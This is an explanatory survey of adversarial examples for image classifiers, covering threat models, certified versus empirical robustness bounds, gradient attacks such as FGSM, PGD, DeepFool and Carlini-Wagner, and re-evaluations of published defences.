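# Adversarial examples in deep learning and why most defences against evasion come without guarantees

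## What an adversarial example is and what a guarantee would have to show

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. In the usual case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the network gives the altered copy a different label. Researchers call this kind of attack evasion because it changes the inputs to a trained model without changing the training data.

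Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, mention attackers who want to get malware past a scanner or advertisements past an ad blocker. They also give a reason to care about adversarial examples when there is no attacker. Suppose a system fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from a perfect one, whereas a deliberate search might find a failure.

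Researchers have proposed many defences, meaning changes to a model or its training that should make such inputs harder to find. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) puts the number of papers on adversarial examples above 3,000. Most defences are supported not by a proof but by an experiment in which the researchers attacked their own model and the attacks mostly failed. How much such an experiment can establish depends on exactly what it means for a model to be robust, which takes a few definitions to state.

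### Scores, margins and gradients

An image classifier is a function that maps a list of numbers to one score per class. Much of the evidence in this field comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the input is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The network assigns an image x the scores F₁(x), …, F₁₀(x), and its prediction f(x) is the class with the highest score.

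The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. The prediction can change only once the margin has shrunk to zero. A large margin alone does not make an image safe, because attacks are measured in pixel values rather than scores, and some networks' scores change so sharply with the input that a tiny change to the image can eliminate a large margin.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network gives the true class less probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which turns the scores into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ), and takes −log p for the true class. The gradient is the list of the loss's slopes, and training uses the slopes with respect to the weights to change them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the slopes with respect to the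 image. This gives 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and each number shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step in the direction that increases the loss.

### Threat models, budgets and norms

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and no defence could prevent that. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

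The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has the complete model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming the white-box case, following an old cryptographic principle that a design's security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse.

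Croce and colleagues define the changes an attacker may make as a set Δ. For an image x with true label y, a successful adversarial perturbation is a change δ in Δ for which the network's prediction f(x + δ) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is the share of images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ. Making no change is allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly.

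Most papers define Δ as all changes whose size, in some norm, is at most a budget ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms in common use. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget may alter every value in the image as long as none changes by more than ε.

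The size of a budget depends on the norm used to measure it. The standard L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by that much produces a change of L2 length √3072 × 8/255, about 1.74. Work on certified networks often uses an L2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14, which is about a twelfth of that length. Even the L2 budget of 0.5 on the RobustBench leaderboard is less than a third of it. But an L2 budget of 36/255 lets the attacker change a single colour value by 36 steps, which the L-infinity budget forbids, so neither set of allowed changes contains the other.

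A guarantee in one norm implies a guarantee in the other, but a much weaker one. A proof of stability for every change of L2 length up to 36/255 implies stability for L-infinity changes up to 36/255 divided by √3072, which is about two thirds of one 1/255 step. In the other direction, a proof for L-infinity changes up to 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 8/255. It is therefore a mistake to rank two networks by certified figures in different norms, however similar the fractions look.

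The budget also rests on the assumption that no allowed change alters what the picture shows to a person. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) checked this for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images that their best network got wrong under attack, and had three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4 label the altered versions. By their criterion, 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those 727, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The study is small and the human judges were insiders, but it suggests that not every "error" at this budget is a failure of the network, and that no classifier should be expected to reach 100%.

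### The first attacks

People had been evading spam filters for years before anyone attacked an image network, and early research on evasion dealt mostly with linear classifiers. Two papers from 2013 showed that neural networks were vulnerable too.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked classifiers trained to detect malware in PDF files. Some were neural networks with one hidden layer. Others were support vector machines, an older type of classifier that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The inputs were counts of about a hundred keywords in each file. Removing content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to a fixed total. The attack used gradient descent to lower the classifier's score for "malicious", pulling each step back inside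 the limit. Against linear support vector machines, it almost always succeeded with 5 to 10 additions. It worked nearly as well for an attacker who had no access to the model and trained a substitute on 100 files that the target had labelled.

The neural networks could also be evaded, although they seemed much more resistant at first because the search stalled after a few steps for most malicious files. Biggio and colleagues found that the networks' score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient could not guide the search. When they added a term to the objective that rewarded resemblance to known harmless files, the search progressed and found ways to evade the networks. Later researchers used the term gradient masking for defects like this, which make a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its adversarial examples.

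Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of image classifiers. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the change r of smallest L2 length that makes the network output that label and keeps every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the wrong label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. The search succeeded on every image they tried, across networks for handwritten digits, the photograph classifier AlexNet, and a network with about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images.

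Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with random noise explains why nobody had found the problem in ordinary testing. On digits, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times larger made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got about half of them right. The team also found that examples built against one network could fool others. They split the digit training set in two and trained networks on each half. Examples built against a network from one half, enlarged to a size of 0.1, fooled a network with a different architecture from the same half 98% of the time and a network from the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors on under 3% of images.

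The same paper suggests one way to obtain a guarantee. Szegedy and colleagues computed, layer by layer, an upper bound on how much AlexNet can magnify a change in its input (its Lipschitz constant). They noted that small enough bounds would prove that there are no adversarial examples, although large bounds do not show that any exist.

### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

A model is robust at an image if no allowed change to the image makes the model misclassify it. One successful attack disproves robustness, but a failed attack shows only that one search did not find a counterexample. There are far too many allowed changes for failed searches to add up to a proof. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack can work.

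For an image with true label y, the margin is F_y minus the highest other score. Let m be the smallest margin among all images within the budget. Leaving exact ties aside, the network is robust at the original image precisely when m is positive. An attack computes the margin at only some of the images within the budget, so the lowest value it finds is at least as large as m. If that value is negative, m is negative too and the network is not robust at the original image, but if it is positive, the margin could still be negative at an image the attack did not try.

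A certification method instead computes a guaranteed lower bound on m, without checking the altered images one by one. If the bound is positive, the network is provably robust at that image against all attacks, including ones not yet invented. If it is negative, the image may have an adversarial example, or the calculation may have been too crude. Computing m exactly would settle the question, but nobody can do this for large networks because the problem is NP-hard even for very small ones, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general.

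Counted over a test set, the two kinds of result bracket the truth:

certified robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

This holds only if all three refer to the same images, network and budget. Two entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, show how different the brackets can be. Both are for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. RobustBench's standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. One entry is a small network from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained so that proofs about it would succeed.

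| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) | Proved robust accuracy (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network of Zhang and colleagues, ranked 92nd | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| Large network of Bartoldson and colleagues, ranked 1st | 93.68% | 73.71% | none |

Of the 10,000 test images, the small network has a proof of robustness for 3,224, and 3,264 survived AutoAttack, so only 40 are undecided. Zhang and colleagues had earlier attacked the network with 200 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small gradient steps within the budget, and 34.29% of the images survived. The stronger AutoAttack reduced that to 32.64%. A future attack may reduce it further, but not below 32.24%, the share of images with a proof.

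The large network has no proven lower bound on its robust accuracy. All four attacks failed on 7,371 of its images, but another attack might succeed, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 73.71%, though few people would expect it to be near zero. Croce and colleagues measured only upper bounds because they judged that good attacks usually come much closer to the true figure than proofs do, especially for networks that weren't trained to be certified. That judgement is reasonable, and the large network is very probably the more robust of the two. But it relies on present attacks being strong, and a similar assumption would have been wrong for the neural networks in the PDF experiments. The small network has a guarantee, but it mislabels more than half of all unaltered images.

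### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof about one network and one input. Raghunathan and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, describe theirs as holding against all attacks "for a given network and input", so each new image needs its own certificate. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, define a certificate as a radius around the input within which the prediction stays the same. This definition doesn't require the prediction to be correct. If a network confidently classifies an image of a truck as a ship, a certificate guarantees that it will also classify slightly altered copies of that image as ships.

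Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, altered photographs so that certified classifiers gave them wrong labels with large certified radii. The certificates were valid. Each guaranteed that any image within the certified radius of the altered photograph would get the same label, so the original, which had a different label, had to lie outside that radius. A certified label can therefore be wrong, and a change larger than the certified radius may still go unnoticed by a person.

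Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly and has a certificate for. Measuring it requires known labels, which are available for a test set but not for the inputs of a system in use. For a new image, the owner of the small network can compute whether the prediction is stable, but can only estimate how likely it is to be right.

If 3,224 of 10,000 test images are classified correctly and certified, the estimate for new images from the same source is 32.2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. This sampling error is larger than the 0.4-point gap the proofs left between the small network's two bounds. The test set supports no estimate for images from a different source, such as another camera or another mix of subjects, although each individual certificate remains valid.

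## Experiments that build adversarial examples with gradients

Every attack in this section follows gradients with respect to the image. The earliest takes a single step. Later ones take many steps, use several starting points, or replace the loss with an objective that is easier to search. Researchers made these changes because earlier attacks missed some adversarial examples.

### The fast gradient sign method

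Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by replacing the loss with a linear approximation. Write J(x) for the loss on an image x with its true label, and g for the gradient of J at x, with one entry gᵢ for each colour value. For a small change δ,

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The approximation treats the loss as if it had the same slopes everywhere nearby as it has at x.

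The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible. An L-infinity budget of ε limits each δᵢ to between −ε and +ε but doesn't tie the entries to one another, so the attacker can choose each one separately: +ε where the slope gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Each product gᵢδᵢ then equals ε|gᵢ|, which is the most it can be. The altered image is

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. To get one particular wrong label, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for that label and subtracts ε · sign(g) instead. Attack software can also clip the result so that every value stays in the range of a real image, an option that the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes.

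The attack needs only one gradient, so it takes about as much computation as processing the image once in training. It changes a pixel value with a tiny slope by as much as one with a steep slope. With an L2 budget, the same derivation gives a change proportional to g itself, so the values with the steepest slopes change most.

### A linear example in which attack and proof coincide

If a two-class classifier's margin is a linear function of the image, w·x + b, an attacker can lower it by moving every input against the sign of its weight. With 10,000 inputs, weights of +0.05 or −0.05, and a change of ε = 0.01 to each input, the margin falls by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5.

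If the signs are random, each input contributes +0.0005 or −0.0005, and most of the contributions cancel. The sum typically has a size of √10,000 × 0.0005 = 0.05, a hundredth of what the aligned change produces, although both changes move every input by the same amount. Szegedy and colleagues saw this kind of gap between adversarial changes and random noise.

Suppose an image has a margin of 2. The aligned change lowers the margin by 500ε, so the margin reaches zero at ε = 0.004, about one step on the 0-to-255 scale. With random signs, ε would have to be about 0.4 for the typical change in the margin to be that large.

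The same arithmetic also proves a limit on every attack. No input can contribute more than 0.05ε, so no change within the budget can lower the margin by more than 500ε. The prediction therefore cannot change for any ε below 0.004, and the attack succeeds for any ε above it. The upper and lower bounds on robustness are equal, so no other attack can succeed with a smaller ε. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method likewise gives the most damaging change within the budget for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for two classes. Their example told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the attack at ε = 0.25.

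Deep networks are not linear, and a single extra unit is enough to break the argument. Most networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z and so put a bend in the function. Suppose that the margin depends on the change t to one colour value as

1 + 50t − 350 · max(0, t − 0.004)

and that t may lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01. At the original image, where t = 0, the slope is +50, so an attacker who follows the gradient lowers t. The fast gradient sign method goes to t = −0.01, where the margin is 0.5. The linear calculation predicts that no allowed change can lower it further. But at t = 0.01 the margin is −0.6, and the label flips. The attack moved in the wrong direction and the supposed proof is false, for the same reason: both relied on the slope at one point.

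### The first results on digits and photographs

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1. That is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones. A softmax classifier, which is a linear model that turns its scores into probabilities, mislabelled 99.9% of the altered test digits. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

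On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images at ε = 0.1, with an average probability of 96.6% on the wrong labels. The team had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε isn't directly comparable with the 8/255 of later work. The paper also includes a demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes, but gives no error rate for it. A change of 0.007, equal to the smallest bit of an ordinary image file, altered the label that the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

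Averaging several networks did not help much. When the team trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting weights and attacked their combined output, the error rate on MNIST was 91.1%. Attacking just one of the twelve still raised the group's error rate to 87.9%.

### The linearity hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues had guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, and that highly nonlinear networks make such pockets possible. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, many tiny changes add up. If the n weights have average size m, changing every input by ε in the direction that raises the score raises it by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while ε stays the same. Engineers choose ReLUs and similar units because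 nearly linear networks are easier to train, but on this account the same near-linearity makes the networks vulnerable.

Several observations supported their explanation. An attack derived from a linear approximation needed little computation and worked on every kind of network they tried. When they moved a digit steadily along the direction of the gradient's signs, the scores followed nearly straight lines and the wrong labels filled long unbroken stretches, which suggests that adversarial examples don't lie in small pockets. They also tested a radial basis function network, a nonlinear model that gives a high score only near certain stored points. It still mislabelled 55.4% of the altered digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. When a linear softmax classifier and a maxout network both mislabelled the same altered digit, they chose the same wrong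 label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network and the maxout network.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) raises the main objection, that the effect of the change grows with the number of inputs but so does the margin it has to overcome. Doubling the height and width of the image in the example above gives 40,000 inputs, and the aligned change at ε = 0.01 now shifts the margin by 20 instead of 5. If the margin has also grown fourfold, from 2 to 8, the label still flips at ε = 0.004.

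Tanay and Griffin tested whether images with more pixels make a classifier easier to fool. They enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed changes with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the side length gives 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

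Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly, so the only efficient way to change its answer was to turn the right half grey and then the other colour, which a person would call a real change of class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin instead argue that real images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images, and that a classifier's boundary can lie at a slant very close to that part while still separating the classes correctly.

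Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested how close neural networks are to being linear. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and their algorithm finds every piece along a chosen straight line exactly. Between a black image and a CIFAR-10 test image, they counted an average of about 2,600 to 14,000 pieces, depending on the network. The much shorter line from an image to its fast gradient sign version also crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Under the strict form of the hypothesis, the image and its fast gradient sign version would lie on the same piece.

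The number of pieces would not matter if they all had similar slopes, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. They differed by more than 250% on average, so the tangent plane describes these networks poorly even at the distances the attack covers.

I think both results are compatible with the attack's success. To raise the loss, the signs of the starting gradient only have to match those of the later slopes more often than chance, because thousands of small agreements add up. The linear argument explains fairly well why a single step, which takes little compute, so often works. It doesn't explain which classifiers are vulnerable, and it gives no assurance that a classifier is safe when the step fails.

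### Smaller steps with the basic iterative method

If the slopes change along the way, an attacker should stop and measure them again. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a method that does so, the basic iterative method. Starting from the original image x₀ = x, it repeats

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

where ∇J(xₖ) is the gradient at the current image and α is a small step size. The clipping pulls each value back to within ε of its original and to between 0 and 255. Kurakin and colleagues used α = 1, one step on that scale, and chose the number of repetitions as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. For ε = 8 that means ten steps, just enough to reach the edge of the budget and adjust slightly.

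"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the basic iterative method with the fast gradient sign method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the network Inception v3. The fast gradient sign method's single step halved the accuracy with an ε of only 2. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32 and fell to almost zero only near 128, where people could no longer recognise the pictures either. Every change allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 32, along with vastly many more, so the plateau reflects the attack's inability to use the larger ε. The basic iterative method caused more errors at every ε below 48, after which it too stopped improving.

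A variant targets the label with the lowest predicted probability. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it because an untargeted attack on ImageNet often only changes the label to a similar one, such as another breed of sled dog. This variant made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε. The researchers warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) discusses an even plainer sign that the single step was failing. An earlier paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a network can give that image only one label. The network therefore could not have been as robust as the reported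 accuracy implied. This simple argument does not reveal the failure at smaller budgets.

A network can also easily learn to withstand single-step attacks without becoming robust in general. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that networks trained on single-step examples could become more accurate on altered images than on clean ones. The attack uses the true label to compute its change, which leaves regularities in the image that the networks had learned to recognise.

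### Random starts and projection with PGD

The basic iterative method always starts at the original image. In the one-pixel example above, it would move in the same wrong direction as the single step, and more steps wouldn't help, because the slope is +50 all the way from t = 0 down to t = −0.01. But the slope is −300 above t = 0.004, so a search that starts anywhere there moves to the adversarial example at t = 0.01.

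Mądry and colleagues made random starting points part of the standard attack. Their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows:

1. Choose a random image within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss there and move each value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, meaning replace it with the nearest allowed image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, and if the label has not changed, start again from another random image.

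For an L-infinity budget, the projection is the same clipping as before. For an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and, if the total change is longer than ε, shortens it to ε. Delattre and Cao (2025) present this L2 form in their tutorial, *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*.

Mądry and colleagues wanted to know whether such a search finds the worst changes or just some bad ones. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. The searches ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points in the budget, but the final losses were all very similar, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist PGD, although the latter had much lower losses.

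From this they conjectured that PGD is about as good as any attack that uses only gradients. If so, a network that resists PGD resists all attacks of that kind. They added that an isolated point with much higher loss might exist. A random search is more likely to miss such a point when more values have to be right together. In the one-pixel example, 30% of the starting points lead to the adversarial example, so ten tries miss it less than 3% of the time. If instead twenty values all had to start in the right 30% of their ranges, the chance per try would be about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and even 100,000 tries would almost certainly fail. The experiment makes that kind of hidden weakness look unlikely for the networks they studied, but it is weak evidence about networks with very different loss surfaces, such as those with defences that interfere with gradients.

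Their tests also show how much a reported accuracy depends on the attack. The table gives the results of white-box attacks on two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples, one for MNIST (ε = 0.3) and one for CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255).

| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps (MNIST) or 7 steps (CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
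| PGD, 100 steps (MNIST) or 20 steps (CIFAR-10) | 91.8% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 random starts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss, 40 steps (MNIST) or 30 steps (CIFAR-10) | 94.0% | 46.8% |

Every row tests the same two networks, so each network's true robust accuracy is the same throughout. It is at most 89.3% for the first network and 45.8% for the second. Testing the CIFAR-10 network only with the fast gradient sign method would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

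### The nearest boundary with DeepFool

All the attacks so far set a maximum perturbation size, ε, and search within it for a change that alters the label. Another approach is to search for the smallest change that alters the label. Szegedy and colleagues had posed the problem this way, but their optimiser was slow. The fast gradient sign method was quick but much too coarse, since it always perturbs the input by the full ε, even when a smaller change would be enough.

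Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from the linear case, where the answer is a formula. If the margin is f(x) = w·x + b, the decision boundary is a flat surface, and the shortest route to it runs straight along w. The change is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, and its own length is |f(x)| / ‖w‖. With 10,000 weights of size 0.05, ‖w‖ is 5, so an image with a margin of 2 lies 0.4 from the boundary in the L2 norm. Spread over 10,000 inputs, this is 0.004 each, the same change as before, because the weights all have the same size.

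DeepFool computes a network's gradient at the current image, treats the network as linear, and moves the image to the resulting linear boundary. If the real network still gives the old label, the algorithm repeats the process from the new image. With more than two classes, it computes the distance to the linearised boundary of every other class and moves to the nearest. At the end, it enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the network's real boundary. Usually fewer than three steps were enough.

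On a CIFAR-10 Network in Network model, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 2.4% for the older optimiser of Szegedy and colleagues and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about one second per image on a laptop, compared with more than 50 seconds for the optimiser and 0.2 seconds for the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step. On GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method's changes were about 25 times as large as DeepFool's in L2 norm.

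That last comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which is not designed for the L2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for all images, the smallest that fooled the network on 90% of them. In the L-infinity norm, the method's changes were still two to three times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The single-step and DeepFool measures of robustness differed enough to distort conclusions about training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Robustness improved a great deal by the single-step measure but much less by DeepFool, which also showed a loss of robustness after the first pass that the single-step measure did not detect.

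DeepFool is a greedy algorithm. At each step it moves the input toward the boundary that appears nearest from the current point, and it stops as soon as the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest change. The length of the change it returns is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a nearer adversarial example may lie in a direction that looked unpromising at the start.

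### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner went back to the approach of Szegedy and colleagues, which weighs the size of the change against a loss, and rebuilt its parts. Their L2 attack looks for an altered image x′ with a chosen wrong label t by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term keeps the change small. The second, multiplied by a constant c, pushes towards the wrong label. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) sets out the details of both. In the notation of the previous section, where Fᵢ is the score of class i, the loss is

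ℓ(x′) = max(highest score other than Fₜ − Fₜ, −κ)

When κ is zero, ℓ is positive while any other class scores higher than t, and zero once t has the highest score. After that, making the network more confident doesn't reduce ℓ, so the search only shrinks the change. With a larger κ, ℓ keeps falling until t leads every other class by at least κ. Carlini and Wagner used the resulting high-confidence examples to attack other networks, because such examples transfer more reliably.

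Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, can lose gradient information that the margin keeps. If the true class leads by 40 points, the network gives the wrong class a probability of about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the slope of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score is about as small. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that slope to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient gets no information about how to lower the true class's score. The slope of the margin with respect to the same score is 1, however large the lead. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a related reason to prefer the margin: scores respond to the input more nearly linearly than probabilities do.

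The second repair keeps pixel values within the required range of 0 to 1. Clipping them after each step can disturb the optimiser, so Carlini and Wagner write each value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every number v, and let the optimiser change v freely.

If the constant c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is almost unchanged and keeps its correct label. If c is too large, the search finds the wrong label but gives little weight to keeping the change small. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of another attack library, describes the aim as finding the smallest c for which the attack still succeeds. The software does this by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success, with a full optimisation for each value. It stops when c passes a set maximum, and it also limits the number of steps in each optimisation.

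Carlini and Wagner's attacks are far slower than DeepFool, but they can keep shrinking a change after the label flips, while DeepFool stops there. On undefended networks, they found smaller changes than earlier methods in every comparison. In one case on ImageNet, they fooled Inception v3 by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. Carlini and Wagner had designed the attacks to test defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier methods almost completely, and the attacks succeeded against it on every image.

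### How a local search can fail

Each of these attacks is a local search that repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and moves the image a short way. Deep networks have loss surfaces with many peaks, and the gradient at one peak doesn't show whether a higher one exists elsewhere. A failed attack therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. It could if the surface had only one peak there, because a careful search would reach it.

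When an attack fails, its settings may be the cause. It can jump over a narrow region of adversarial examples if its steps are too long, or run out of steps before reaching one if they are too short. In Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, PGD took seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. A pixel value that starts at one end of its range has to move 16 to reach the other, and seven steps cover at most 14. For their hardest test they used 20 steps, and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. On MNIST, increasing the number of random starts from one to 20, with 100 steps each, reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3%.

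The loss function also matters, and no single choice is best for all networks. The margin loss works where cross-entropy gives vanishing gradients, but it was slightly weaker than cross-entropy on Mądry and colleagues' two networks, even with ten more steps on CIFAR-10. An evaluator who has tried only one loss doesn't know whether the other would have succeeded.

Uesato and colleagues define the true adversarial risk, L, as the average over images of the highest loss that any allowed change can produce. Researchers can only measure L̂, the average loss under a particular attack. The difference, L − L̂, is the model's obscurity to that attack, and it is never negative. An ordinary estimate of test error is as likely to be a little too high as too low, and a larger test set makes it more precise. But a weak attack always makes the defence look more robust than it is, and testing on more images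 does not correct this.

Uesato and colleagues attacked five published defences with a search that estimates slopes from the network's outputs at pairs of nearby points. Because the points are a finite distance apart, the estimates can show a trend that the exact gradient at one point does not show. When Uesato and colleagues reproduced the attacks from the original evaluations, four of the defences kept between 15% and 75% accuracy. Under the new attack, all four fell below 10%. One of them, a network that removes noise from images before classifying them, went from 75% to zero on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. The fifth defence, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, stayed at about 47%.

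That result supports the conjecture about PGD for networks trained on PGD examples, but shows that it doesn't hold for defences in general. A network that makes gradients uninformative can leave all the searches in this section unable to move from their starting points, much as flat scores did in the 2013 PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues. The attacker then needs another source of gradients, and finding one requires knowing how the defence works.

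Recent accounts are consistent with this assessment. Delattre and Cao still treat training against PGD as the benchmark for defences without proofs, and list gradient masking as a main reason other defences fail. Brau and colleagues noted in 2026 that published defences have repeatedly failed against attacks "stronger or merely better-tuned" than those in the original tests.

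## Re-evaluations of published defences

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of a particular defence. Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly re-measured the accuracy of published defences under adaptive attacks, usually within the limits the defenders had set, and found that most of the claimed robustness disappeared.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes how a network is trained. It uses a temperature T, a number that divides the scores before they become probabilities:

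pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/T)

The defender trains one network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A second network then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. When deploying the second network, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

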